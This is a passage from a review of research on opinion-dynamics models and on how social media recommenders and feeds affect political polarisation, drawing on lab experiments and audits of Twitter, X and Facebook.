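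The detection method was accurate in experiments where a random 5% to 20% of users were strategic. The blogs were an easy case because every honest blog on a side had the same innate opinion. On a real platform, a sincere user whose views are unusual for their community could look like a strategic one.

### Platforms that profit from engagement

Candogan, Immorlica and colleagues (2022), in *Social Learning under Platform Influence*, add a platform to a continuous-time version of DeGroot's rule. There are two media outlets, with opinions of 1 and −1, and the platform always shows users the one on their side. A user's opinion changes at the rate

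Σ_j a_ij(x_j − x_i) + b(±1 − x_i),

where b is the strength of the platform's influence. The sign depends on the user's current opinion, so someone who changes sides starts to see the other outlet.

Without a platform, everyone would eventually agree. With one, two equal groups can end up with a permanent gap of

2b/(2aβ + b),

where a is the total influence of a person's contacts and β is the share of those contacts in the other group. Candogan and colleagues prove that this formula is approximately right for large random networks in which people have enough ties. It has the same form as the Friedkin-Johnsen formula for two groups, with the outlets in place of innate opinions. The platform supplies the fixed point that DeGroot's people otherwise lack.

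If a quarter of people's contacts are in the other group and a = 1, the permanent gap is 0.33 for a weak platform (b = 0.1) and 1.33 for a strong one (b = 1). Groups that start with a smaller gap move apart, and groups that start with a larger one move closer together. Even when the groups move closer, the permanent gap is larger than it would be without a platform.

Unequal starting positions can remove the gap. With b = 0.125 in the same network, groups that start at 0.5 and −0.5 end up 0.4 apart. Groups that start at 0.9 and −0.1 are equally far apart at first, but the group at 0.9 soon pulls the other past neutral. The platform then shows everyone the same outlet, and all opinions drift to the extreme value of 1.

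A platform can also shrink the gap by mixing its content. If three quarters of what users see comes from their own side's outlet and one quarter from the other, the average slant and the permanent gap are both halved. In simulations with a third, centrist outlet, the final gap was smaller when the platform treated a wider range of users as moderates and showed them centrist content.

In the model by Wu and colleagues, the platform moved users' opinions closer together because the opinions it repeated to them grew milder, whereas the outlets here never change. Candogan and colleagues also assume that agreeable content maximises engagement. If people respond more to posts that anger them, a platform with the same goal might show them the opposing outlet.

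*A Model of Online Misinformation* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2023) derives the platform's choice of how much homophily the sharing network has, instead of assuming it. Users see an article one after another and decide whether to share it. They enjoy positive reactions but don't want others to call them out for spreading misinformation.

Homophily has two opposite effects on engagement. It keeps an article from circulating widely, but it also makes users less careful, because like-minded readers are less likely to object. The second effect matters most for unreliable articles. Acemoglu and colleagues find that platforms have the strongest incentive to create filter bubbles when content is unreliable and divisive and users are already polarised. Platforms have less reason to restrict the audience for reliable articles, so the profit motive need not lead them to separate the groups.

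The model predicts who shares what, not how opinions change, so a more segregated network does not by itself imply a wider opinion gap between groups. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) also objects that models of this kind represent the algorithm as an abstract policy, so they cannot identify which part of a recommender a platform should fix.

A regulator could limit segregation directly by requiring platforms to show all users content from across the ideological spectrum, a standard described in a VoxEU article about the same research. In the model, this leads users to check facts more often. The threat of censorship can also persuade a platform to reduce homophily, because it would lose engagement if its articles were taken down.

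### Defences against manipulation

Gaitonde and colleagues also consider a defender who cannot change the network but can make some people harder to influence, for example by teaching them to recognise fake news. The defender first divides a fixed amount of protection among the people in the network, and the adversary then attacks as effectively as possible. Finding the best division is a convex optimisation problem.

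Suppose Ben is connected to Ana and Cal, who are not connected to each other, and an adversary wants to create disagreement. If all three are equally protected, the adversary can cause disagreement of up to 0.25R². The best defence makes changing Ana's or Cal's opinion use 12.5% more of the adversary's budget and changing Ben's use 25% less, which lowers the maximum to 0.22R². Ben needs the least protection, even though he has the most contacts, because the most damaging attack gives Ana and Cal opposite opinions.

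Jalan and Papachristou suggest that platforms discourage misreporting by making users' past positions easier to see, so that exaggeration is harder to keep up. This would presumably work better against a user who suddenly adopts an extreme position than against a user who has always lied.

Defending an election can conflict with narrowing the gap. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal again have innate opinions of 1, 1 and −1, and a manipulator has made Ben stop listening to others, as in the scenario of Ristache and colleagues. A defender could persuade Cal to stop listening too. The average expressed opinion would return from 0.67 to 0.33. But Ana and Ben would express 1 and Cal −1, so the gap between the groups would be 2, the same as the gap between their innate opinions.

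## Do people change their opinions as the models assume?

Most of the predictions so far assume that people move towards the opinions they hear, and many also assume that an innate opinion pulls them back. Laboratory experiments support both assumptions for small groups. It is less clear how people react to political opponents, and if they react differently from what the models assume, the predictions about a platform can reverse.

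### Small groups and the Friedkin-Johnsen rule

Noah Friedkin and his co-workers have tested the rule on small groups. Participants privately record their opinion on an issue, discuss the issue and record their opinion again. Each then divides a fixed number of chips among the group's members, including themselves, to show how much each person influenced their final opinion. The researchers apply the rule to the first opinions and the chip counts, then compare its prediction with the final opinions.

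*A Theory of the Evolution of Social Power* (Friedkin, Jia and Bullo, 2016) describes one such experiment, in which 30 groups of four discussed 15 issues in a row. People whose opinions had carried more weight on earlier issues tended to become less open to influence on later ones. The platform models leave out this change because they keep the weight of each person's innate opinion fixed.

Friedkin and Bullo (2017), in *How truth wins in opinion dynamics along issue sequences*, studied questions that have a right answer. UC Santa Barbara, where both work, describes these as issues with "a communicable method for obtaining a true opinion", so a member who knows the method can explain it to the others. Groups still run a substantial risk of settling on a false answer. Friedkin and Bullo conclude that the pattern of influence within a group does much to explain whether it reaches the right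 one. In the model, a member who is right persuades the others only if they give that member's opinion enough weight.

The chips matter because the rule is very flexible without them. Biondi and colleagues count n² + n parameters in its general version for a group of n people. A group of four therefore has 20 parameters, while one discussion produces only four final opinions. But participants hand out the chips after the discussion, and someone who has ended up close to another member's position may credit that member with influence for that reason. This would make the rule fit better than it should.

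Wang and Kleinberg justify the rule as the only one whose predictions have been confirmed by a sustained line of human-subject experiments. They cite eleven works, nine of them co-authored by Friedkin, including the 1990 paper that proposed the rule. The other two, a study of influence among social media users and a case study of the negotiations for the 2015 Paris climate agreement, are not laboratory experiments. The cited works do support the rule, but much of that support comes from Friedkin and his collaborators.

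The experiments also test a different version of the rule. They measure how open each person is to influence, whereas most of the theorems about platforms calculate it from the person's ties. If every tie has weight 1, a member of a four-person group keeps 25% of the weight on their innate opinion, and a user with 200 contacts keeps 0.5%. Experiments on groups of four can't show whether people with many contacts are that easy to influence.

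### Averaging or Bayesian reasoning?

In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020) compared DeGroot's rule with Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian reasoner works out how much independent information each contact's opinion contains, while someone following DeGroot's rule simply averages the opinions and may count the same information twice if it arrives through two contacts. The experiments placed 665 Indian villagers in 2011 and 350 university students in Mexico City in 2017 in networks of seven. Each participant received a private, unreliable clue about which of two possibilities was true, then guessed. In later rounds, participants saw their contacts' previous guesses and guessed again.

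Because participants could pass on only a guess, the researchers tested a coarse version of DeGroot's rule in which people follow the majority of their contacts. They looked for behaviour that separates this from Bayesian reasoning:

| Behaviour that a Bayesian would avoid | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a wrong guess because a tight-knit cluster agrees on it | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Failing to copy a contact who sees everything one sees oneself, and more | 82.9% | 54.5% |
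| Reacting to contacts after learning which way most of the clues pointed | 94.5% | 60.0% |
| Reacting to a contact who sees nothing that one does not see oneself | 93.1% | 61.4% |

Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian. The standard errors are large, at 13 and 18 percentage points, so there may have been no Bayesians among the villagers, and the true share among students could be from about 15% to 85%. The second row of the table is also weaker evidence than it looks. Agranov, Gillen and Persitz (2024), in *A Comment on "Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks"*, showed that copying such a contact is the best choice only under stricter conditions than the original paper stated. Some participants who did not copy may therefore have been reasoning well.

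Earlier experiments that Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite also gave mixed results. In networks of three people, participants' choices were consistent with Bayesian reasoning, but in networks of four, where people could pass on exact numbers, they double-counted information much as DeGroot's rule implies.

The first row of the table matters for the gap between groups. Suppose three friends make the same wrong guess, and each has one contact outside the trio who is right. Each friend sees two wrong guesses and one right one, so under majority rule they stay wrong forever. They would switch if each gained three more outside contacts who were right. Under ordinary averaging, one outside contact would be enough to bring everyone to agreement eventually. A platform could therefore keep two groups apart permanently, even if nobody had an innate opinion, as long as people mostly saw yes-or-no signals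 such as likes and had enough contacts on their own side.

### From seven people to a platform

In small experiments, the researchers decide who hears whom, so two participants' opinions cannot become more similar because similar people chose each other. Platform data usually cannot rule out that explanation. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people shift towards opinions they hear, at least for a while and on questions that do not divide them politically.

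These discussion experiments leave out most of what makes a platform different. Participants in a four-person discussion hear everyone, cannot unfollow anybody and know that the conversation will soon end. A platform user with hundreds of contacts may read only the few whose posts appear first in the feed. Political opponents on a platform may also have reason to dislike each other and to defend their own camp, but Chandrasekhar and colleagues' participants were anonymous to one another and had no such reasons.

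### Do opposing views backfire?

The best-known evidence that opponents can push people away comes from *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, by Christopher Bail and colleagues (2018). They surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent voices on the opposing side.

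Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative, by roughly 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations depending on how closely they had followed it. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but this change was not statistically significant. The design is strong because participants were randomly assigned to receive the offer. However, the accounts mostly shared messages from political elites, while a link recommendation usually introduces an ordinary user. The same people might react differently to an ordinary user, such as a former classmate.

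Later work suggests that such backfire is uncommon. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter showed more than 10,000 people corrections of false political claims on 52 issues. No correction made people believe the false claim more strongly. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock found no backlash in three large survey experiments, even under conditions that should have favoured it. These results don't contradict those of Bail and colleagues, whose participants saw a month of partisan messages rather than single pieces of information. But the later studies make it risky to treat backfire as the normal response to an opponent.

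Survey experiments also mostly report averages, and the average opinion can shift towards the information even if some people move away from it. This affects the size of the models' predictions more than their direction. In the network of 200 people with five cross-group ties each, the gap is 0.18 if all the ties attract. If one of each person's cross-group ties instead pushes the two people's opinions apart, as strongly as the other ties pull opinions together, the gap is 0.29. With two such ties per person, it is 0.67. Contact still narrows the gap in both cases. With three, repulsion outweighs attraction and opinions move apart without limit, so the model would need a cap at the ends of the scale.

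In this model, cross-group recommendations therefore do harm on average only if backfire outweighs attraction. The survey experiments suggest that it usually doesn't, but a platform that singled out the most provocative opponents could change that.

### Favouring evidence for one's own side

People can also move apart without being repelled by anyone. In 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence about whether it deters crime. Both sides accepted the findings that supported their view, criticised the others and reported that their views had become stronger. Psychologists call this biased assimilation.

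Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2013), in *Biased assimilation, homophily, and the dynamics of polarization*, added it to DeGroot's rule. Opinions x run from 0 to 1, and a person's next opinion is

(wx + xᵇS) / (w + xᵇS + (1 − x)ᵇ(D − S)).

Here w is the weight on the person's own current opinion, D is the total weight of their ties, and S is the sum of their contacts' opinions, each weighted by the strength of the tie. The bias b controls how strongly people favour support for their own side, and b = 0 gives DeGroot's rule. Suppose someone at 0.7 hears from a balanced source at 0.5, with w = D = 1. Without bias they move to 0.60. With b = 1 they stay at 0.70, and with b = 2 they move to 0.73, further from the source.

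Dandekar and colleagues prove that when ties are mutual, no round of averaging under DeGroot's rule can increase disagreement, however strong the homophily. This is consistent with Chitra and Musco's result, because Dandekar and colleagues call a process "polarising" only if it raises disagreement above its starting level. In Chitra and Musco's model, the platform undoes only some of the moderating effect of social influence.

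With biased assimilation, the outcome depends on the balance between bias and homophily. Take two equal groups that start on opposite sides of 0.5, equally far from it, with everyone in a group holding the same opinion and giving no extra weight to their own current one. Let c be the share of each person's contacts who belong to the other group. The theorem then amounts to this:

- If b is below 2c, everyone ends at 0.5.
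- If b is at least 2c but below 1, the groups settle at two different opinions.
- If b is 1 or more, they go to opposite extremes.

In the network of 200, 25% of each person's contacts are in the other group, so people with a bias of 0.3 reach consensus. If a recommender cuts that share to 10%, the two groups end up with opinions of about 0.89 and 0.11, however mild their opinions were at the start. The split appears when the share falls to 15%. Consensus is far more fragile here than in Chitra and Musco's model, where the gap grows smoothly as contact falls.

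The theory also covers book recommenders. Each book is "red" or "blue", and the share of red books a person owns represents their opinion. One algorithm picks a random book the user owns, then a random other owner of that book, and recommends a random book from that owner's collection. If people's red shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a user whose books are 70% red gets red recommendations about 57% of the time. A user who accepts both colours equally readily therefore becomes more moderate. But if the user is biased, and accepts 70% of red recommendations and 30% of blue ones, about 75% of the books they accept are red, so they become more extreme.

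A second algorithm repeats the random walk many times and recommends the book the walk reaches most often. In a large enough network, that book is red every time, so this algorithm makes even unbiased users more extreme. Dandekar and colleagues attribute polarisation both to people's reactions and to showing only the top result.

They also suggest a remedy, "surprising validators", who are people similar to the user but with the opposing view on the issue. Their version of this idea gives more weight to contacts who seem to agree with the person, and they state that each update can then only lower disagreement. This isn't true in general. Suppose a person at 0.9 has two stubborn contacts at 1 and one at 0. The formula with b = 1 moves them to 0.95, and disagreement rises from 0.83 to 0.90. Their argument relies on the theorem about DeGroot's rule, which requires the weights people use to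 match the ones that measure disagreement.

### One platform under five rules

Michael Mäs and Lukas Bischofberger (2015) studied how the effect of personalisation depends on the way people change their opinions in *Will the Personalization of Online Social Networks Foster Opinion Polarization?*. They simulated personalisation under two theories of influence. In the first, people who agree give each other new arguments and so become more extreme. Personalisation then increases polarisation, because it brings more like-minded people together. In the second, people distance themselves from those who differ too much from them, so personalisation reduces polarisation by keeping opponents apart.

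A small calculation shows how much can change. Two groups of 100 people start with opinions of 0.25 and −0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the update rule includes innate opinions, they equal these starting values. Each person has 20 contacts, five of them from the other group. Personalisation reduces those five to two and replaces the other three with people from the person's own group.

| How people react to others | Final gap with 5 cross-group contacts | Final gap with 2 |
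|---|---|---|
| They average opinions (DeGroot) | 0 | 0 |
| They average, but keep an innate opinion (Friedkin-Johnsen) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| They ignore opinions more than 0.4 away (bounded confidence) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| They favour support for their own side (b = 0.3) | 0 | 1.56 |
| They keep an innate opinion and opponents repel them slightly | 1.00 | 0.63 |

In the last row, each cross-group tie has a weight of −0.05 in the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. The same platform does not change the gap under two rules, widens it under two and narrows it under one. Under biased assimilation, it turns agreement into near-total division.

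*Polarisation and Influence in Online Social Networks* (Mihaila, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested two opinion rules on the same recommendations, using 350 artificial networks of 400 people each. The recommender scores possible ties with Node2Vec, adjusts the ranking to favour pairs with different opinions or from different communities, and adds enough ties to increase the original number by 30%.

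Recommendations that favoured people with different opinions lowered polarisation under DeGroot's rule but raised it slightly under bounded confidence. The thesis measures polarisation as the average distance from a neutral opinion. Under bounded confidence, people ignore anyone whose opinion differs from theirs by 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1, so many of the recommended ties had no effect and replaced ties that would have had one. Favouring people from different communities lowered polarisation under both rules, presumably because some of them held similar enough opinions to listen to each other.

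All these effects were small. Under DeGroot's rule they ranged from 0.003 to 0.025, on a scale where evenly spread opinions would be 0.25 from neutral on average. Mihaila ran each simulation for only ten rounds, and under DeGroot's rule people moved a tenth of the way towards their contacts' average in each round, so longer runs might give different results.

### Sentiment scores as opinions

Real data might settle which rule is right, but most of this theory relies on data that are poor evidence about opinions. Musco and colleagues, Chitra and Musco, Chen and Rácz, Rácz and Rigobon, Wang and Kleinberg, and Jalan and Papachristou all used the same two small networks from Twitter and Reddit. When their results agree, it is partly because they used the same data.

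The papers treat the data differently. Chitra and Musco take the sentiment of users' posts as their expressed opinions, while Wang and Kleinberg take the sentiment of each Twitter user's first-hour tweets as that user's innate opinion. *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model* describes the Twitter opinions as "ground-truth" and credits Musco and colleagues with generating the Reddit ones. Musco and colleagues themselves write that Abir De's team had derived opinions from users' text with language-processing tools.

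Calculating innate opinions from expressed ones means running the model backwards, with s = (I + L)z. For one person with ties of weight 1, this gives

s_i = z_i + (number of contacts) × (z_i − contacts' average opinion).

Any error in measuring z_i is thus multiplied by the number of contacts plus one. Reddit users have 32 contacts on average, so an error of 0.05 in a user's sentiment score becomes an error of about 1.7 in their innate opinion, on a scale from −1 to 1. Chitra and Musco clip values outside the scale to its nearest end and call the result a rough estimate.

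This may explain why the Reddit users seemed so close to consensus before the platform intervened. If their innate opinions were only noise at 1 and −1, social influence would average nearly all of it away. In a random network where each user has 32 ties, expressed opinions would be only about 0.03 from their mean. In the Reddit data, the distance before the intervention was at most 0.04. The 700-fold rise in polarisation on Reddit could then largely reflect how the researchers prepared the data.

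Sentiment also doesn't reliably show which side someone is on. A tweet celebrating a party's victory and one celebrating its defeat can both score as positive. According to Wang and Kleinberg, the Twitter scores come from a tool taken from a study of how weather affects mood, and the Reddit scores come from a general program for analysing word use. *Demarcating Endogenous and Exogenous Opinion Dynamics* (2021) also scored the tweets about the Delhi election by sentiment, and kept only whether each was positive or negative.

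The Delhi election is also an awkward choice for a model with two poles. Musco and colleagues note that three major parties won roughly equal shares of the vote, and a single line from −1 to 1 cannot place supporters of three parties at equal distances from one another. A score of zero is also ambiguous. Starnini and colleagues point out that a neutral opinion and an abstention may differ. Someone whose posts are half angry and half happy gets the same score as someone with no view.

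Finally, the models don't specify how long a round lasts. With 5% of attention going to the other group, DeGroot's rule halves the gap in about seven rounds. The groups therefore come together within weeks if a round is a day, but over generations if it is a four-year election cycle. Theorems about where opinions settle don't depend on the length of a round, but they assume that opinions settle before the network changes.

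### Estimating the rule from platform data

A single snapshot of opinions can't test the Friedkin-Johnsen rule if innate opinions are unknown. For any ties and expressed opinions, the formula s = (I + L)z gives innate opinions that fit perfectly, unless some fall outside the scale. Ana, Ben and Cal express 0.75, 0.50 and −0.25. Their innate opinions might be 1, 1 and −1, with Ben and each of the other two influencing each other. Or they might be expressing their innate opinions, with their existing ties having no effect. A recommended tie of weight 1 between Ana and Cal would narrow the gap from 0.88 to 0.50 in the first case and to 0.38 in the second, so the same data support different predictions about the platform.

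Researchers therefore need repeated measurements. *Learning the Influence Graph of a High-Dimensional Markov Process with Memory* (2024) reviews several methods for estimating influence weights from them. One starts from a known network of connections and estimates the strength of each tie from the sentiment of users' posts over time. Another uses only opinions at the start and end, but for many separate discussions. A third needs only one discussion but assumes that most pairs of people don't influence each other.

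Researchers make these assumptions because there are so many unknowns. If influence can differ in each direction, the small Twitter network has 7,276 weights, and each round of measurement yields only 548 opinions. Even with perfect data, researchers would need at least 14 rounds. If they did not know who was connected to whom, they would have to estimate almost 300,000 possible weights, which would take 547 rounds.

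Even with more data, two friends who change their minds together because they read the same news would look just as if one had influenced the other. *Demarcating Endogenous and Exogenous Opinion Dynamics* tries to separate posts that respond to contacts from posts that respond to outside events, using Twitter discussions of two elections, a court verdict and two football stories. A list of follows also does not show which posts the feed displayed, so an estimated weight mixes how much a user trusts a contact with how often the platform showed that contact's posts. Researchers need to know the two separately to predict the effect of a new ranking.

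*Social Learning in Community Structured Graphs* (2023) uses Twitter data to compare traditional social learning with a version that adapts more readily to new information. Only the adaptive version could reproduce the divided opinions in the data. This counts against rules that always end in consensus, but several other rules would also have produced a lasting division.

In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of bounded confidence in replies in a Reddit politics forum, replies about COVID-19 on Twitter, and follows among Twitter users who discussed contentious topics such as abortion. They measured the range of opinions among the people each user replied to or followed, and compared it with the range in randomly rewired networks where everyone kept the same number of contacts.

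The real ranges were narrower in all three datasets. The difference was moderate in the two reply networks, at about 0.6 standard deviations, and largest in the follow network. Many users also tolerated more disagreement on one side of their own opinion than on the other, usually toward the locally dominant view.

Bounded confidence, in which people ignore distant opinions, would produce these patterns. But influence also makes contacts more alike, and a recommender can connect people who are already similar. Luan and colleagues describe their results as a pattern in who interacts with whom and do not model how opinions change. The data can't show whether a user who came across a distant opinion would ignore it, move towards it or move away.

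*Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (2026) tests whether the Friedkin-Johnsen rule is compatible with the data researchers usually have, a few yes-or-no opinions per person. This is a more modest goal than estimating every weight. Passing this kind of test would be weak evidence about the size of the gap between groups. In the network of 200, everyone in one group would answer yes and everyone in the other no, whether the gap was 0.18 or 2.

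## What data from deployed recommenders show

A recommender affects people's opinions by changing whom they hear, whatever rule they follow when forming those opinions. Researchers can observe this change by recording whom a real platform suggests or which posts it shows, but they have done so far more often for feeds than for link recommendations. *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations* (2017) still called the effect of friend suggestions on the diversity of people's networks a key open question.

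### Twitter before and after "Who to Follow"

Twitter launched "Who to Follow" on 30 July 2010 and gave it to all users within about a week. It showed three suggestions at a time next to the timeline, often friends of friends. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) compares new follows in the weeks before the launch with those in the weeks after the rollout. The researchers preferred this to counting clicks on the suggestions, because some people who click would have followed the account anyway, and others notice a suggestion and follow later.

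| New follows | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number per day | 7.7 million | 9.5 million |
| To accounts with up to 10,000 followers | 75% | 71% |
| Eventually returned | 38% | 36% |
| Between people who already shared a contact | 72% | 75% |
| Median number of shared contacts | 5 | 7 |

The percentages barely move because people would have made most of these follows without the feature. If those follows were split among accounts as before, then by a rough calculation 46% of the extra 1.8 million follows a day went to accounts with more than 10,000 followers, compared with 25% of follows before the launch.

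After Twitter launched its recommender, accounts with at least 100,000 followers gained new followers about 50% faster, while those with fewer than 10,000 gained them about 15% faster. In Twitter's records from 2015, the recommender suggested accounts roughly in proportion to their number of followers, with slightly fewer suggestions per follower for the most popular accounts. Su and colleagues prove that a two-step walk along the ties of a random network also recommends each account roughly in proportion to its number of followers.

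Without suggestions, popular accounts grow slowly for their size. Accounts with over a million followers had been growing by 0.1% a day, and those with 100 to 1,000 followers by 0.3%. If suggestions add 0.05% a day to both, the larger accounts grow 50% faster and the smaller ones only 17% faster. Users were also more than three times as likely to accept a suggestion to follow one of the most popular accounts.

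The sudden jump is strong evidence that the feature created ties, at least in the short run. Some of those ties might have formed later anyway, and the data omit follows that users cancelled before August 2011. Long-run effects are harder to judge, and in the simulations by Zhang and colleagues they could differ considerably from the immediate effects.

Su and colleagues had no data on opinions, so we can't tell how many of the new ties joined people from different opinion groups. The rise in shared contacts fits the simulations by Santos and colleagues, in which the recommender favours pairs of people who share contacts. The shift towards popular accounts could give those accounts more weight in the average opinion, because they don't follow most of their followers back.

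It is also unclear what a network without a recommender would look like. Su and colleagues suggest that users might turn to lists compiled by other people, which could favour popular accounts even more. Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, has such lists, called "starter packs", which any user can put together without an algorithm. They accounted for up to 43% of daily follows, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026). *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (2025) examined about 335,000 packs and found that the benefits went mostly to the accounts listed in them, which may reinforce the advantage of popular accounts.

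### Accounts that follow every suggestion

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024) describe their study, *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, as the first audit of Twitter's friend recommender in use. Before the 2022 US midterm elections, they created 20 automated accounts, each of which began by following one candidate in one of five close Senate races. Half of the accounts then followed everyone Twitter suggested, twice a day. The other half followed people their existing contacts had retweeted. Each account stopped adding people once it followed as many as the median real follower of its candidate did.

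The researchers also sampled 928 of those real followers. They labelled an account left-leaning or right-leaning if at least 80% of its election-related retweets came from influencers on that side, and neutral otherwise. The table shows how many of the followed accounts were on the same side as the starting candidate.

| How the account chose whom to follow | Started with a Democrat | Started with a Republican |
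|---|---|---|
| Twitter's suggestions | 41% | 20% |
| People its contacts retweeted | 51% | 79% |
| Real followers' own choices | 47% | 43% |

Accounts that relied on Twitter's suggestions ended up with the fewest political allies. The people they followed were closely connected, and 72% to 77% of the follows among those people were mutual, compared with 61% in the networks that grew through retweets. These denser clusters were also more politically mixed, so a recommender can increase clustering without separating the parties, even though many studies treat dense clusters as a sign of an echo chamber.

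However, an account can follow fewer allies without following more opponents. Duskin and colleagues also report an index that compares ties outside the party with ties inside it. In five of the six groups, the index equals 1 minus twice the share of allies, which means it counts neutral accounts as outsiders. They interpret high values as evidence of more cross-party ties, but Twitter may have suggested many apolitical accounts instead of opponents. Two of the accounts that started with a Republican ended up following more left-leaning than right-leaning users, but the averages don't show how common cross-party suggestions were. If attention is fixed, the effect of these suggestions on the gap between groups depends on their frequency.

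The sample is also tiny, with five accounts in each group until a suspension left one group with four. The accounts had blank profiles, never posted and started from a single follow, so a few early suggestions could have shaped everything that came later. In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) used a simulated platform to examine how the number of friends and session length affect the results of such audits.

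Neither comparison group represents Twitter without a recommender. The real followers could have used "Who to Follow" for years, and retweets are a particularly partisan way to find new contacts. Duskin and colleagues say that changes to Twitter's data access have made their audit impossible to repeat.

### Political positions in X's recommender

A recommender has much more information about an established account than about a new one that follows a single account. For *Recommender system in X inadvertently profiles ideological positions of users*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) used a browser extension to collect 2.5 million "Who to Follow" suggestions that X showed to 682 volunteers in France between January 2023 and May 2024.

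X's recommender represents each user as a list of numbers and tends to suggest accounts whose lists match the user's. X keeps these lists secret, so one study searched for the lists that best explained X's suggestions and who follows whom, using 256 numbers per user as X does. On suggestions set aside for testing, the reconstructed lists ranked a real suggestion above an account that X had not suggested about 70% of the time.

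Recommending the friends of friends with the most shared contacts did worse than chance, at 42%. This casts doubt on simulations that assume a strong preference for shared contacts. That assumption may fit Twitter in 2010 better than X in 2023, although the result also depends on which accounts the researchers included in the test.

One direction in the reconstructed space had a correlation of 0.89 with users' left-right positions. The correlation was 0.56 for age and 0.38 for gender. Chance can't explain the political result, because 256 random numbers per user would typically produce a correlation of only about 0.18 across the 8,249 users whose left-right positions were available.

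A more serious problem is that both sides of the comparison rely on follows. The left-right positions in the dataset are inferred from which members of parliament people follow, and the reconstruction also uses the follow network. The correlation is therefore good evidence that a recommender can learn political positions from follows, but weaker evidence about how precisely X's system represents them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti reply that if part of X's data is enough to learn these positions, the full system can learn them too.

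They then removed the political information from the reconstruction and generated 50 new suggestions per user. The left-right spread of the suggested accounts increased by about half a standard deviation, while the topics those accounts posted about hardly changed. So at least in this reconstruction, political sorting makes suggestions more politically uniform but isn't needed to match people's interests. No real user saw the new suggestions, however, and people might reject an account that shares their interests but not their politics.

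These results are compatible with the 2022 audit, because a recommender can suggest a politically mixed set of accounts to a new user and a narrower set to someone whose follows show a clear political position. The two studies also cover different countries and periods.

Neither study follows users' opinions. In *Auditing the Effect of Social Network Recommendations on Polarization* (2021), Ramaciotti Morales and Cointet simulated opinion change on real Twitter networks in which they could place users on several ideological dimensions. They used well-known recommenders to add ties and assumed that opinions changed by DeGroot's rule. Some recommenders increased polarisation and others reduced it, on a measure that combines opinions with network structure. The study did not test Twitter's own recommender.

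### Feeds that favour one side

Most of the recent audits examine feeds. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) compares Twitter's ranked feed with its chronological one, using 20 automated accounts from the 2022 midterms. The political slant of what an account saw depended mostly on whom it followed. Ranking shifted that slant slightly to the right for every group of accounts.

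Studies of later elections also found uneven exposure. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites an audit by Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, who ran 120 automated accounts on X during the 2024 US presidential election. Right-leaning accounts benefited most when X showed users posts from people they did not follow. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) analysed posts by 436 German politicians to examine what users would see if they followed comparable leading politicians from every party in parliament. X's default feed showed more content from the far-right AfD than from any other party. Engagement explained part of the difference, but unknown factors related to party also contributed.

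A feed that favours one party, like a link recommender that favours the majority, could shift the average opinion without changing the gap between groups. To estimate the effect on the gap, researchers need to know how exposure differs between users on opposite sides.

### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook

The classic study of that difference, now mainly of historical interest, is *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015). Bakshy, Messing and Adamic used data from July 2014 to January 2015 on 10.1 million US users who stated their ideology in their profiles. They selected 226,000 links to "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, and scored each by the average ideology of the people who shared it. This let them measure how much news from the other side remained at each stage.

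| Hard news from the other side | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| If users saw what random people shared | 45% | 40% |
| Among links their friends shared | 24% | 35% |
| After feed ranking | 23% | 34% |
| Among links they clicked | 21% | 30% |

The last two rows are approximate because they apply the paper's estimates of how much ranking reduces the chance that a story from the other side is shown, and how much users' choices reduce the chance that it is clicked. In Facebook's summary by Bakshy and colleagues, stories from the other side made up 29.5% of the links that friends shared, 28.9% of those in the feed and 24.9% of those clicked, for all users together.

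Ranking had a small effect on both liberals and conservatives. If it weakened every cross-group tie by 8% (the paper's estimate for liberals), the opinion gap in the model network of 200 people would grow only from 0.18 to 0.20. This calculation assumes that seeing a news link influences people as much as hearing a friend's opinion, so it probably overstates the effect of ranking.

Friends made the largest difference, especially for liberals. The paper concluded that individual choices limited exposure more than algorithms did. But Facebook suggests friends through "People You May Know", so people do not choose their Facebook friends entirely on their own. In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Solomon Messing, a co-author of the paper, acknowledged that the conclusion had ignored the possible influence of friend recommendations. The second row of the table therefore includes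 an unknown contribution from the link recommender.

### Websites or single stories?

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) extended this work to 208 million US users during the 2020 election. It also included posts from pages and groups, while the earlier study covered only links shared by users. Its segregation index is 0 if liberals and conservatives see the same sources in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no sources in common.

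One study found that ideological segregation was high, and that it rose from the news users could have seen to the news that appeared in their feeds, and again to the news they engaged with. It also found a substantial set of sources with an almost entirely conservative audience, and misinformation was most common among these sources.

In a letter that *Science* published with a reply as *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), Messing disputed the claim about ranking. The increase in segregation after ranking appeared when the researchers grouped stories by website, but not in the overall figures for individual stories. Grouping by website hides segregation if the two sides read different things on the same site, such as opposing columnists in one newspaper.

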